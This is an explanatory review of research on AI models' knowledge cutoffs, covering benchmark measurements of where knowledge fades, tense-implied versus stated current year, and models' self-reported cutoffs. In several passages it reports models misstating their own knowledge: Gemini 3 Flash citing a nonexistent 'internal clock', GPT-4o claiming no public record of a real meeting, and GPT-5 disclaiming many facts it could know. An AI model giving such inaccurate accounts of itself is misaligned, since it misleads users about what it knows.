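The two tests date different points in the decline of a model's knowledge. For GPT-5.6 Sol, Li and colleagues report a cutoff of June 2026, four months after OpenAI's published date of 16 February, and call OpenAI's dates relatively conservative. Their fitted decline starts in November 2025, so its midpoint is around the beginning of March, close to Shankar's late February cutoff for the GPT-5.6 family. Most of the four-month gap therefore comes from measuring the end of the decline instead of its middle.

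Someone who needs reliable answers should use the date when the model's average score starts to decline. A researcher testing forecasts should use a date no earlier than the end of the decline, and preferably the release date, because the model may still know individual facts from months where its average score is low.

### Why knowledge fades instead of stopping

A model's scores would decline gradually for events closer to its cutoff even if all the training text stopped on one day. Suppose a model can recall an event after training on 40 articles about it. A major event gets hundreds of articles within days. A medium one gets 30 in its first month and 2 in each later month, so it reaches 40 after six months. A minor one gets 20 in its first month and 2 in each later month, so it takes eleven. On a test with equal numbers of each, the model would score 100 percent for events at least eleven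 months before the cutoff, 67 percent for those six to eleven months before it, 33 percent for the most recent ones, and 0 percent for events after the cutoff.

Real tests mix events of many sizes, which smooths these steps into a slope. Shankar points out that lucky guesses about the near future extend the slope past the cutoff. Different parts of the training text can also end on different dates, which would stretch the decline further.

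GPT-5's score on *LLMLagBench*'s leaderboard declines gradually, from 1.86 for May 2024 to 0.91 for July, 0.51 for September and 0.03 for December. OpenAI's published cutoff, 30 September 2024, comes after most of this decline. Gemini 3 Pro's score falls much faster, from 1.57 for November 2024 to 0.63 for December and 0.14 for January 2025. Gemini 3 Pro may need fewer articles to learn an event, or Google may have given more weight to recent text, but no test has distinguished between these explanations.

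### Several cutoffs in one model

The article counts also suggest why a cutoff varies by subject. Many articles repeat a country's inflation rate, but few mention the day a stock index reached its monthly low. For Haiku 5.5, Li and colleagues found that the decline ended in March 2026 for market movements, in June for industries and in August for the economy and policy. They found no decline for individual assets. The August date is less certain because it is at the end of the range their procedure allows.

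Gemini 3.8 Flash has a measured cutoff of March 2026, but only its knowledge of the economy and policy shows a clear decline. The curves for the other three subjects are flat between September 2025 and September 2026. The model's knowledge of those subjects may have ended earlier, since Google DeepMind warns that it may stop at January 2025 in some domains. The curves would also be flat if the model had never learned much about those subjects.

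GPT-5.6 Sol answered 64 percent of the American questions correctly and 54 percent of the Chinese ones, but its accuracy stopped falling in March 2026 on the American questions and in June on the Chinese ones. The test can't show whether language or country causes these differences, because all the questions in Chinese are about China and all the questions in English are about the United States.

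Training in stages is another possible cause. A developer might finish the main pretraining on text up to one date and then add a smaller amount of newer text. *LLMLagBench* suggests this for Sonnet 4, with initial pretraining up to early 2023 and selective updates afterward. The leaderboard offers some support, since Sonnet 4's score fell to 0.54 for April 2024 and then recovered to 1.21 for November. The November questions were not generally easier, since Moonshot's Kimi K2 scored below its 2024 average on them. Extra text from late 2024 would explain the recovery, but fewer refusals might too.

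The February 2023 boundary is weaker evidence for separate stages. It is the first boundary for twelve models from nine developers, and so many companies are unlikely to have ended a training stage in the same month. A shared cause is more likely, such as harder questions from March 2023 onward or less web text about the events in them. Gemini 3 Pro scored 1.86 for both February and March 2023, so the questions are answerable, but a weaker model could well lose points on them without having reached a cutoff.

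### The unexplained gap in Claude Opus 5

Anthropic's *Claude Opus 5* lists May 2026 as both the reliable cutoff and the training-data cutoff of the model, which Anthropic released on 24 July. In Shankar's quiz, however, the model's knowledge seemed to match that of models with a January 2026 cutoff. The gap remained when Shankar tried other kinds of questions.

Shankar estimates that the knowledge of Anthropic's models from Opus 4.7 onward all ends around late December 2025, and speculates that they come from a single pretraining run. If so, Anthropic may have added later text to Opus 5's training that contained little news and few package versions.

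Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), a disclosure about Opus 5, is compatible with this explanation but does not confirm it. It describes many datasets with different cutoffs, including web pages, users' conversations and text written by other models. Anthropic collected some of them as late as July 2026, but it does not give a date for each dataset, and a web page collected in July may be years old. The disclosure therefore does not show how much of the training data covers events in early 2026. *FinCutBench* does not test Opus 5, so only Shankar's work supports the finding.

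### Which published dates the measurements support

The table compares published cutoffs with measured ones. *LLMLagBench* reports drops between segments, Shankar reports the midpoint of the decline, and Li and colleagues report its end, so a difference of a month or two between columns means little.

| Model | Published cutoff | Measured cutoff | Source of measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | October 2023 | October 2023 | *LLMLagBench* |
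| GPT-OSS-120B | July 2024 | September 2023 | *LLMLagBench* |
| Grok-4 | November 2024 | November 2024 and January 2025 | *LLMLagBench* |
| Gemini 3 Pro | January 2025 | December 2024 | *LLMLagBench* |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | February 2025 (reliable), July 2025 (training data) | February 2025 | Li and colleagues |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | August 2025 | January 2025 (main drop) | *LLMLagBench* |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | January 2026 | Late December 2025 | Shankar |
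| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16 February 2026 | Late February 2026 | Shankar |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16 February 2026 | June 2026 | Li and colleagues |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | March 2026 | March 2026 | Li and colleagues |
| GPT-6 Astra | 30 April 2026 | June 2026 | Li and colleagues |
| Claude Opus 5 | May 2026 | Similar to models with a January 2026 cutoff | Shankar |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | June 2026 | June 2026 | Li and colleagues |

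The measurements support the published cutoff dates for Grok-4, Gemini 3 Pro, Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.6 Sol. They also agree with GPT-4o's date, though its refusals make that agreement less informative. For Gemini 3.8 Flash, they support the published date only for the economy and policy.

For Haiku 4.5, the measured date matches the reliable cutoff rather than the later training-data cutoff, as expected from Anthropic's distinction between the two. The model's accuracy fell from 37 percent for January 2025 to 27 percent for February, which is close to guessing. However, the middle 90 percent of the resampled dates run from July 2024 to April 2025, so the exact match is partly luck.

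Anthropic gives June 2026 as both the reliable cutoff and the training-data cutoff for Haiku 5.5. In Li and colleagues' test, the model's accuracy starts to fall in October 2025 and has reached its low level by June 2026. The match supports June as roughly the end of the training text, but not as a date through which the model's financial knowledge is reliable.

GPT-6 Astra can correctly state some financial facts from after its published cutoff of April 2026. This is consistent with OpenAI's disclosure that it collected some of the training data as late as August 2026. Using the model to test forecasts of May 2026 is therefore risky, even though that month falls after the published cutoff.

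The published cutoff dates for GPT-OSS-120B, Opus 4.5 and Opus 5 are the hardest to reconcile with the test results. Anthropic states on its help page that it trained Opus 4.5 on data up to August 2025, but the model scored 1.09 for January, 0.46 for April and zero for June and August. Sparse training data from the final months and refusals to answer could each explain part of this gap. A forced-choice test on the same months would show how much the model had learned about them.

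## The year a model implies and the year it states

A model whose measured knowledge cutoff is in 2023 could still treat 2021 or 2025 as the present. Van Adrichem and colleagues measured the year a model treats as the present in two ways. They inferred a tense-implied year from the verb tenses the model prefers, and they got a stated year by asking the model. In OLMo 2, the open model they studied most closely, both years were within about a year of the training cutoff after fine-tuning. However, the researchers could change either year while barely changing the other, which suggests that the two don't come from a single belief.

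### Reading a year from verb tense

The tense test gives a model a short phrase such as "In 1960 there" and records the probability of each possible next word. "Was" or "were" treats 1960 as past, while "is", "are" or "will" treats it as present or future. The researchers repeat this for every year in a range, such as 1950 to 2050. The tense-implied year is the first year for which

P(was) + P(were) < P(is) + P(are) + P(will)

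This table uses invented numbers to show the calculation.

| Phrase | "was" or "were" | "is", "are" or "will" | Other words |
|---|---|---|---|
| In 2020 there | 86% | 8% | 6% |
| In 2021 there | 75% | 19% | 6% |
| In 2022 there | 52% | 42% | 6% |
| In 2023 there | 31% | 63% | 6% |
| In 2024 there | 11% | 83% | 6% |

The tense-implied year here is 2023. The totals matter more than the most likely single word. For example, the 31 percent for 2023 could be 25 for "was" and 6 for "were", and the 63 percent could be 20 for "is", 23 for "are" and 20 for "will". The model would then write "was" more often than any other word, even though the present and future forms together are twice as likely as the past forms.

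The definition puts present and future together because English often uses the same verb for both. "In 2025 there is" could describe the present or continue with "an election scheduled". The five words cover over 90 percent of the probability on average in every model tested, so ignoring other words loses little. The phrase also has to be this simple because added context can fix the tense. After "In 2030, they said that in 2027 there", the right verb is "were" no matter what year it is now.

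### How closely tense follows the training data

Van Adrichem and colleagues ran the test on 13 base models, which are pretrained but not fine-tuned. The year implied by tense differed from the training-data cutoff year by 0.85 years on average. Cheng and colleagues' method, which uses perplexity on dated Wikipedia pages, was off by 2.71 years. Six of the 13 models show the pattern.

| Base model | Training-data cutoff | Tense-implied year | Tense-implied month | Lowest perplexity |
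|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-NeoX 20B | September 2020 | 2020 | May 2020 | March 2020 |
| OLMo 7B | February or March 2023 | 2022 | January 2023 | February or March 2020 |
| RedPajama 7B | June 2023 | 2021 | January 2023 | June 2019 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | December 2023 | 2022 | April 2023 | May 2019 |
| OLMo 2 1B | December 2023 | 2023 | January 2024 | October 2018 |
| OLMo 2 7B | December 2023 | 2024 | January 2029 | September 2018 |

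The comparison slightly favors the tense test because that test works in whole years. 2020 counts as exactly right for GPT-NeoX, while the perplexity estimate for the same model counts as six months off. Truncating the perplexity estimates to whole years lowers their average error to about 2.4 years, which is still nearly three times the tense test's error. The two methods also measure different things, since perplexity identifies the dominant version of a page rather than the end of the training text.

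The months in the table come from a finer version of the test, which inserts a month into the phrase. Its average error is 0.75 years, but more than half of that comes from OLMo 2 7B, whose switch appears in January 2029. The average error for the other 12 models is less than five months. The month test is therefore usually better than the year test, but someone applying it to a single model with an unknown cutoff can't tell whether that model is another exception.

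The tense-implied year was too early for eight models, correct for four and too late only for OLMo 2 7B. Models could show this bias toward early years if they simply follow the more common tense in their training text. Suppose the text ends in December 2023. Of 100 sentences that begin "In 2022 there", people wrote 55 before or during 2022, using "is", "are" or "will", and 45 in 2023, using "was" or "were". People had an extra year to look back on 2021, so 60 of 100 sentences about that year use the past tense. The more common tense therefore changes from past to present or future at 2022, a year before the text ends.

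Van Adrichem and colleagues made such tallies from samples of OLMo 2's training text. The model's developers pretrained it first on a large general collection from the web and then on a smaller, curated one, and the researchers sampled both. One tally counted only the exact phrase "In [year] there" followed by one of the five verbs. A looser tally counted sentences that contained "in", a year and one of the verbs anywhere.

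| Source of the tense-implied year | After the first stage | After the second stage |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B | 2021 | 2023 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 2022 | 2024 |
| Tally of the exact phrase | 2020 | 2024 |
| Looser tally | 2017 | 2023 |

The tense-implied year moved later with the curated text in both models and both tallies. The models' tense probabilities were closer to the tallies than to a baseline that used only the overall frequency of each tense, regardless of year. The tense-implied year therefore seems to come from the mix of text a model is trained on. This would explain why a relatively small collection, used last in training, moved it by two years.

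The switch from past to present also appeared with six other templates, such as "In the magic show in [year], there magically". The researchers tested these with a dictionary's worth of verbs. They also tried 12 sentences in which the verb comes before the year, each in the past and present tense, such as "The party was fun in [year]" and "The party is fun in [year]". The probability of both versions rose toward the cutoff and then dropped sharply. The drop is weaker evidence about tense, because years after the cutoff are rare in the training text and would make any sentence containing them less likely.

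### Asking for the year directly

The stated year is the average of a model's answers to ten prompts, rounded to the nearest whole year. A base model can only continue text, so it gets openings such as "Today, the year is" and "Write a story about the current year. Story: The year is". A fine-tuned model gets matching instructions, such as "As of today, what is the year?" Some prompts are less direct, for example asking what year it is and which day of the week Valentine's Day falls on. The researchers generate each answer by always picking the most likely next token. They also record the model's confidence, which is the probability it gave to the year it chose.

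The standard deviation of a model's stated year is as important as the average, because the average can be a year that the model never named. After pretraining, OLMo 2 1B's stated year averaged 2011 across the prompts, with a standard deviation of 15.0 years. Nine answers of 2016 and one of 1966 would give those figures.

| OLMo 2 version | Stated year | Standard deviation across prompts | Average confidence |
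|---|---|---|---|
| 1B, first pretraining stage | 2015 | 2.3 years | 4.3% |
| 1B, second pretraining stage | 2011 | 15.0 years | 6.1% |
| 1B, after supervised fine-tuning | 2023 | 0 | 60.0% |
| 7B, first pretraining stage | 2016 | 3.7 years | 5.0% |
| 7B, second pretraining stage | 2016 | 3.8 years | 5.7% |
| 7B, after supervised fine-tuning | 2023 | 0 | 52.5% |

Before fine-tuning, the base models stated scattered years that were far too early, even though they switched tense at 2023 or 2024. After fine-tuning, they answered 2023 to every prompt, with about ten times the confidence. Later training stages hardly changed the answer.

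The fine-tuned models are consistent, but 2023 is a poor estimate of the current year. Their cutoff is December 2023, so a release even one month later would fall in 2024. OLMo 2 still answers 2023 with a probability above one half. The prompts may make models look more willing to answer than they are, because the researchers selected ten prompts that all four versions, base and fine-tuned, would answer with a year. This largely excluded refusals, which are common when people ask this question in ordinary use.

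### Removing and shifting the years in the fine-tuning data

Fine-tuning could determine the year a model states in two ways. It teaches the model to answer the question asked, and it shows the model many examples that mention particular years, most often 2023. Van Adrichem and colleagues separated these effects by fine-tuning OLMo 2 1B again on altered versions of the same data, the public Tülu 3 collection. A control run on the unaltered data gave 2023 on every prompt, with 47.5 percent confidence.

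One altered version of the data omitted every example that contained a number of 1000 or more, which left 76 percent of the data. The resulting model answered 2021 on nine of the ten prompts and gave no year on the tenth. So learning to follow instructions was enough to make the answers agree, even with no years to copy. But the model's confidence was only 19 percent, and its answer was two years earlier than the control's. The deletion also removed everything else those examples taught, so the missing years may not account for the whole difference. The experiment doesn't explain why the model settled on 2021. Pretraining is the obvious source, but 2021 matches neither the year OLMo 2 1B stated at the end of pretraining (2011) nor the year at which it switched tense (2023).

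For the other versions, the researchers kept all the examples and added a constant to every four-digit number. A shift of +6 turns 2023 into 2029, and also turns a price written as 1500 dollars into 1506 dollars. They trained eight models with shifts from −35 to +200 years. Seven gave the shifted year, even when it was 2223, and the eighth missed by one year. This is strong evidence that the year a fine-tuned model states comes from the years in its fine-tuning examples. A developer who reuses old example conversations to fine-tune a new model may therefore cause it to state an old year, however recent its pretraining text is.

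### What carries tense inside the model

As a model processes text, each token passes through a stack of layers. At every layer the token has an activation, a long list of numbers that the later layers use. Van Adrichem and colleagues looked for a single direction in these lists, or "one-dimensional subspace", that carries the tense belonging to a year. An activation has one value along a given direction, in the way that a point on a map has one value for how far north it is. The test for such a direction in OLMo 2 7B goes as follows:

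1. Run the model on "In 1960, there", which leads to a past-tense verb.
2. Run it on "In 2040, there", which leads to a present or future verb, and save the value along the direction at the last token of "2040".
3. Run the 1960 phrase again, but replace its value at that position with the saved one and leave everything else alone.
4. Check whether the model now prefers a present or future verb.

The researchers used about 20,000 pairs of phrases with years from 1000 to 4000 to search, through training, for the direction that made this swap work most often. They then tested it on other pairs and found a working direction at the last token of the year in layers 4 to 22 of the model.

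Several controls suggest that the direction is real. Both years required the same tense in 14 percent of the test pairs, so a swap that changed nothing would score 14 percent. A randomly chosen direction also scored 14 percent. The search found no working direction in a copy of the model with random weights, and values from phrases like "In summary there" did not control the tense.

More surprisingly, when the researchers took the value from the 1789 in a calculation such as "999 - 1 + 1789 is", the swap worked more than 90 percent of the time in five early layers, but only about a third of the time by layers 20 and 22. The direction apparently reflects how large a year-like number is in the early layers, and only later whether the number refers to a time. It encodes whether the year in the phrase counts as past or future, which is different from storing the current year. The experiment did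 not find a place in the model where the current year is stored.

A cruder technique, called a knockout, supports the same conclusion. The researchers set the output of part of the model to zero, at one token and across five neighbouring layers, and measured how much the tense changed. The largest changes came from zeroing early layers at the year and later layers at the final word of the phrase. Information about the year seems to start at the year's tokens, then move to the position where the model picks the verb.

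Knockouts showed no such pattern for the stated year. The researchers used the prompts "What is the date today?" and "What is the current year?", and rewrote them as "Date today:" and "Current year:". They put two examples before each prompt so that the model would produce a year. The most influential token was often the first, even when it had nothing to do with time. Language models tend to direct a lot of attention to the first token regardless of its content, so its influence probably has little to do with dates. The other important tokens and layers changed with the wording and format.

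The result is good evidence that the stated year doesn't use the same route as tense, but weaker evidence that it has no consistent route. The researchers trained a search for a direction for tense but used only knockouts for the stated year. The knockout tests also measured only the first three digits of the year, such as "202", so they could not detect a mechanism that distinguishes 2021 from 2023.

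### Trying to change both years

If a model had a single belief about the current year, changing that belief should change both the year it states and the verb tenses it uses. Van Adrichem and colleagues tried three ways of making such a change in OLMo 2 1B.

The simplest method was a system prompt that read "The current year is" followed by a target year. The tests covered all 351 years from 1900 to 2250. A model with ordinary fine-tuning stated the target year 50.7 percent of the time. A version whose fine-tuning examples had included a system prompt with the year 2023 did so 94.6 percent of the time and missed by less than half a year on average. Models evidently learn to use a supplied year when their fine-tuning includes one. The year implied by the model's verb tenses matched the target only 1.4 percent of the time in the ordinary model and 1.7 percent in the other.

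The researchers also tested the shifted fine-tuning data, because it had moved the stated year so well. Finally, they edited the weights directly. They used ROME, which rewrites a single fact, to change the ending of "The current year is". They used MEMIT, which rewrites many associations at once, to teach the model new tenses for phrases such as "In 1999 he" and "During 1999 they". The table gives the tense-implied year after each attempt.

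| Target year | System prompt | Shifted fine-tuning data | Edit aimed at the stated year | Edit aimed at tense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 2022 | 2020 | 2023 | 1988 |
| 2005 | 2020 | 2020 | 2023 | 1999 |
| 2008 | 2020 | 2020 | 2022 | 2005 |
| 2017 | 2020 | 2020 | 2022 | 2017 |
| 2029 | 2029 | 2029 | 2022 | 2029 |
| 2041 | 2024 | 2040 | 2020 | 2041 |
| 2058 | 2030 | 2050 | 2022 | 2060 |
| 2223 | 2023 | 2022 | 2020 | 2223 |

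The two edits barely affected each other's targets. The edit aimed at the stated year hit all eight target years exactly but left the year implied by tense between 2020 and 2023. The edit aimed at tense brought the implied year within six years of every target, while the stated year stayed at 2022 or 2023. This is the clearest evidence that the stated and implied years are separate. A developer could presumably update both by applying both edits to one model, but the researchers do not report that combination.

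Every backward shift of the fine-tuning data left the tense-implied year at 2020, so being only three years off the 2017 target doesn't show that the shift worked. Forward shifts of 6, 18 and 35 years moved it most of the way to the target, reaching 2050 for the 2058 target. Among the forward shifts, only the one to 2223 fell back to around 2020, although Van Adrichem and colleagues write that this happens for more distant targets. Forward shifts probably worked better because the pretraining text contains very few sentences of any kind about 2035, but an enormous number of past-tense sentences about 2005, which a short round of fine-tuning cannot outweigh.

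The tense-implied year always stayed between 2019 and 2030, so prompting could match at most 12 of the 351 target years. It matched about six, or 1.7 percent. For example, the model switched tense at 2029 when told it was 2029. A prompt clearly can't make this model write as if it were 1950 or 2200. But developers normally supply a date a year or two after the cutoff, and the test includes too few target years that close to show that prompting fails for them.

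The researchers then repeated the prompting test on larger and newer models, including Google's Gemma 3 and Alibaba's Qwen3.5.

| Model | Stated year matches target | Tense-implied year matches target |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 100% | 15.7% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 28.8% | 1.4% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 23.1% | 39.9% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 98.6% | 31.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 29.6% | 25.6% |
| Qwen3.5 0.8B | 57.0% | 0.3% |
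| Qwen3.5 2B | 34.5% | 36.2% |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 100% | 0.6% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 100% | 1.1% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 100% | 53.3% |

No model reliably got both the stated year and the tense right, and model size did not predict performance well. Qwen3.5 4B and 9B always stated the supplied year but almost never changed tense to fit it. In Gemma 3 4B and Qwen3.5 2B, however, tense matched the target year more often than the stated year did, so the results don't support a general rule that tense is harder to change. Qwen3.5 27B matched on tense for 187 target years spread over three and a half centuries, so a supplied year often does affect that model's tense. The experiment did not include the largest commercial models, where this effect could be even stronger.

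### Whether verb tense shows a belief about now

Tense is an attractive measure because the prompt doesn't have to mention today's date, so a memorised reply about the date can't interfere. But a tense-implied year can arise without any belief about the present, since simple phrase counts from OLMo 2's training text also yield one.

A base model also has no particular reason to treat "In 2022 there" as a question about today. It is continuing a document, and the right verb depends on the document's date. If the document could be from any time up to the cutoff, it is reasonable for the model's choice of tense to imply a year slightly before the cutoff, even if the model could work out that people will use it later.

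Van Adrichem and colleagues tried to recover the current year in two other ways, and both failed. First, they replaced the year with an event, as in "During the Winter Olympics in Milan and Cortina, there", using 29 events from 2010 to 2028. A model with a 2023 cutoff should favor "will" for the 2026 games if it has learned their date and compares it with the present. All four versions of OLMo 2 favored the past tense throughout, the fine-tuned ones more strongly. This weakens the case that the models have a general sense of the present, but they may also have failed to connect the event with its date, and sentences that open with "During" and a famous event usually describe the past.

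They also asked models for the latest holder of 18 titles and offices. For example, naming PyeongChang as the most recent host of the Winter Olympics implies that the year is between 2018 and the start of 2022. Base models gave a real but outdated answer 81 percent of the time and a current one 4 percent of the time, and the implied years were scattered. Fine-tuned models refused 54 percent of the questions but gave more recent answers when they replied. Since the training text includes many old pages that name past holders, the answers depend heavily on recall as well as on any belief about the date.

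Another weakness of the definition is that it stops at the first switch. The researchers also report each model's average penalty over the years 1900 to 2250. For a target of 2223, the penalty for each earlier year is −ln(p), where p is the share of probability given to the past tense. OLMo 2 1B, told that the year was 2223, first switched to present or future at 2023. Had it kept favoring those tenses through 2222, each of those 200 years would have added at least 0.69, and the average over 351 years would be at least 0.39. The reported average is 0.30, so the model must have returned to favoring the past tense in more than 40 of those years, which means it does not divide time into a past and a future at a single point. The return to the past tense may be partly because science fiction often narrates distant years that way.

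The tense-implied year is therefore most useful for estimating a base model's training cutoff. It is more convincing evidence of a belief about today's date when it changes in response to information about the date, which happens often in Qwen3.5 27B and hardly ever in OLMo 2 1B.

### The dates that commercial models give

Tense tests, like perplexity tests, need token probabilities, but anyone can ask a commercial model for the date. Shankar charts these answers against the cutoffs estimated from the quiz, with a diagonal line where the two dates are equal. Shankar describes a model on the line as having a view of itself that matches its knowledge, and a model below the line as living in its own past.

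A sensible answer from a model in use would be perhaps six to eighteen months above the diagonal, rather than on it, to account for the lag before release and the time in use. Points far below the diagonal are clear errors, but a point only slightly below may not be, because Shankar allows that the estimated cutoffs could all be off by some amount.

The chart leaves out recent OpenAI models because the API gives them the real date. A user describes this for GPT-5.4 in the forum thread *gpt-5.4 system prompt contains invalid cutoff of 2024-06*.

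A model can give a false reason for the year it states. In Opper's March 2026 poll, Gemini 3 Flash attributed its answer of 2024 to an "internal clock", which it does not have.

### Recognising events from after the cutoff

A model that can accurately place itself in time should also recognise when a question concerns something too recent to be in its training data. It could compare a date in the question with its own estimate of its cutoff, or detect that it has no information about an event that would have been widely reported. In 2024, Price, Panickssery and colleagues found that models could tell past events from future ones, and that probes (simple classifiers trained on a model's activations) did so with 90 percent accuracy. The probes' accuracy shows that the activations contain this information, but the model may not use it when it answers.

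Part of that information could be surprise. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) tested models trained only on historical text, using 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025 from Wikipedia's timelines. It measured surprise in bits per byte, which, like perplexity, is higher when a model predicts a text badly. This measure began to rise around each model's cutoff and was higher overall for later events. But an obscure event from before the cutoff can also be surprising, and a model may have read about an event without being able to recall it. The researchers therefore also asked the models about the events directly. They point out that failing to answer questions about later events is informative only if the model can answer questions about earlier ones.

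Sample answers in *SEAT* (2025), a paper about adding new knowledge to models, show how recognition can fail in conversation. When asked whom Steve Witkoff met in Moscow on 11 April 2025, a model with an earlier cutoff replied that it knew of no such meeting, described Witkoff as a real estate developer, and suggested that the user's information might be incorrect. When asked what role Rosen Zhelyazkov took on in January 2025, when he became prime minister of Bulgaria, it said it could find no such person and guessed that the information might not be public. Neither answer mentioned that the date in the question might be later than the model's training. The model was right not to invent an answer, but it gave the user the wrong explanation for not having one. These are two of three chosen examples, which can't show how often this happens.

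On larger sets of questions, models refuse to answer more often when the events came after their cutoffs. *TiEBe* (2025), a benchmark of notable world events, found that accuracy was fairly stable for events from 2015 to 2022 and then dropped for 2023 to 2025, while most models refused many more questions. Several of the models had cutoffs in 2023 or 2024, so the last period includes events from both before and after their cutoffs, which blurs the change. Sabiá-3, a Brazilian model, also refused unusually often on events from well before its cutoff, so its refusals were a poor indicator of whether an event came after it.

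*LLMs Don't Know What They Know* makes a more precise comparison, using 1,340 dated facts about the US economy, share prices and interest-rate decisions. It first measured where each model's knowledge of such facts ended, then counted how often the model disclaimed knowledge of a fact on each side of that boundary.

| Model | Disclaimed before the boundary | Disclaimed after the boundary |
|---|---|---|
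| GPT-5 | 46% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 57% | 96% |
| GPT-4o | 60% | 97% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 22% | 78% |

GPT-5 never claimed to know a fact from after its boundary, but it also disclaimed knowledge of about 510 of the 1,109 facts from before it. Only 31 percent of all the facts it disclaimed were too recent for it to know, so "I don't know" was a poor sign that an event came after the cutoff. Llama also disclaimed earlier facts, and it claimed to know more than a fifth of the later ones. The questions all named a month, which makes recognition easier than in a conversation where a user mentions an event without saying when it happened.

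These errors matter to researchers who use a model's own answers to choose test material. *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (2026) needed false claims about events not covered in its evaluating model's training data. For each of 20 events, the researchers asked the model for the year, whether it had reliable knowledge of the event, and whether the event came after its training cutoff. They dropped the 12 events that the model's answers marked as known and kept eight. As a further check, they had the model judge 800 false claims about those eight events and give the basis for each verdict. In the final set of 240 false claims, the model attributed one verdict to recalled facts, 122 to general knowledge and 108 to no reliable basis.

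The procedure probably removed the most familiar events, and the second check usefully separates knowing about an event from spotting an implausible claim. But both checks rely on the model's own reports of what it knows. A model that denies knowing facts from the period its training data covers could pass both checks even if that data included some of the eight events. The researchers could test this independently with multiple-choice questions about those events, with no option to decline.

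## What models say about their own cutoff and knowledge

None of a model's weights stores the date its training text ends, and no passage in the pretraining data is labeled as the newest. When asked for its cutoff, the model may repeat a date from its prompt, its fine-tuning examples, or text about earlier models, or it may infer one from the events it can recall.

### Where a self-reported cutoff can come from

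When a model states its cutoff, the easiest explanation to confirm is that it copied the date from the prompt. OpenAI's (2025) message format for its open GPT-OSS models includes a line giving the knowledge cutoff as June 2024, so a GPT-OSS model that answers "June 2024" may be copying that line.

A wrong cutoff date in the system prompt can make a model misreport its own cutoff. In the forum thread *gpt-5.4 system prompt contains invalid cutoff of 2024-06*, GPT-5.4 gave its cutoff as June 2024, cited its system prompt, and said it could not reliably state later facts. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4* gives the cutoff as 31 August 2025, and another user in the thread got news up to June 2025 from the model without a search. The GPT-OSS format also contains the June 2024 date, so OpenAI may have carried over an old line, but nobody in the thread confirmed this. In *Stealth Model Swap?*, a user got the same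 date from GPT-5.5 and suspected that OpenAI had substituted another model. When asked to rely only on its training data, the model named GPT-4o, from May 2024, as the latest OpenAI model it knew. If a line in the prompt was again the cause, as one reply suggested, it changed what the model claimed to know as well as the cutoff it reported.

In the most relevant fine-tuning experiment, van Adrichem and colleagues shifted the years in OLMo 2's fine-tuning examples, and the year the model stated as the present shifted with them. Nobody seems to have done the same for the cutoff. Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Chunky Post-Training*, traced odd behaviour in Tülu 3, another open model, to its fine-tuning data, and found that the causes were often simple, such as an unnoticed correlation in a dataset. Fine-tuning examples could set a model's self-reported cutoff by accident in the same way,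 but that is conjecture.

The third route, text about earlier models, is conjecture, but the answers that *LLMLagBench* collected from 35 models fit it well. Both GPT-OSS models and OpenChat 3.5 gave their cutoff as September 2021, which is OpenAI's published cutoff for GPT-3.5 Turbo, and Gemini 2.0 Flash gave that month as one of two answers. Models made by xAI, Amazon, DeepSeek and Mistral gave October 2023, the published cutoff of GPT-4o. Their measured cutoffs range from January 2023 to the end of 2024. The web contains many conversations in which ChatGPT gives its cutoff, and a model trained on them could learn to repeat that answer, including the date. To test this, a developer would have to remove such conversations and retrain the model.

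The idea that models work out the date from what they remember has the least support. If they did, models with similar knowledge should give similar dates. Mistral Medium 3 and 3.1 both have their last drop in July 2024, but one reported December 2023 and the other November 2024. Three DeepSeek models with drops in the same month reported September 2023, October 2023 and July 2024. A model that reasons at length may still use what it remembers, as some did in Opper's polls, but a quick answer seems to depend more on wording the model has learned or been given.

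### Self-reported cutoffs against published and measured ones

This selection from *LLMLagBench* gives the last drop in each model's score as its measured cutoff.

| Model | Self-reported | Published | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | September 2021 | July 2024 | September 2023 |
| GPT-4o mini | October 2021 | October 2023 | September 2023 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | September 2022 | April 2024 | March 2024 |
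| Grok-4 | October or November 2023 | November 2024 | January 2025 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 9 November 2023 | August 2024 | May 2024 |
| GPT-4o | October 2023 | October 2023 | October 2023 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | December 2023 | December 2023 | September 2023 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | April 2024 | January 2025 | December 2024 |

Grok-4 has two months listed because the paper's text and table disagree. OpenAI's model card for GPT-OSS gives a cutoff of June 2024, a month earlier than the date *LLMLagBench* lists. GPT-OSS's answer of September 2021 suggests that the prompt lacked the line stating the cutoff or that the model didn't use it. The paper doesn't give the wording of its question, and a model's answer can vary from run to run, so small differences mean little.

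Of the 23 models with a published cutoff, 17 gave an earlier date, six gave the same month and none gave a later one. Thin coverage of the final months in the training data would lead models to give earlier dates, and so would old conversations with ChatGPT. The six matches include all four Llama models, although their scores on news drop months before the dates they gave. Meta probably taught them the published date or supplied it in the prompt. The 4B and 27B versions of Gemma 3 both gave 9 November 2023. Two models of such different sizes are unlikely to have recalled the same day independently, so a shared training example is a more likely explanation.

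A model can misstate its cutoff without this affecting its other answers. Grok-4 put its cutoff in late 2023 but rarely refused questions about events up to mid-November 2024, and answered most of them well. GPT-OSS-120B gave a cutoff of September 2021 but refused only 5.9 percent of questions about the period up to September 2023. The process that produces the stated cutoff evidently doesn't control whether these models attempt a question.

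### A denial that one sentence reversed

GPT-4o's answers look much more closely linked to the stated cutoff. When Paleka and colleagues asked when Biden met Xi in 2023, the model first replied that there was no public record of a specific meeting and suggested that the two might have talked by phone. That reply made a claim about the public record, when the accurate answer was that the model's own knowledge might end too early. When the system prompt gave the cutoff as November 2023, GPT-4o gave the correct day and correctly placed the meeting at a summit in San Francisco.

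The second reply described the meeting as "planned" before stating that it took place. This is consistent with the model having read advance reports and filled in the rest, a possibility the researchers concede. Even then, the first reply was incomplete, because the model could have given the likely date instead of only a denial. Paleka and colleagues recommend leaving a few months between a model's published cutoff and the first event in a forecasting test.

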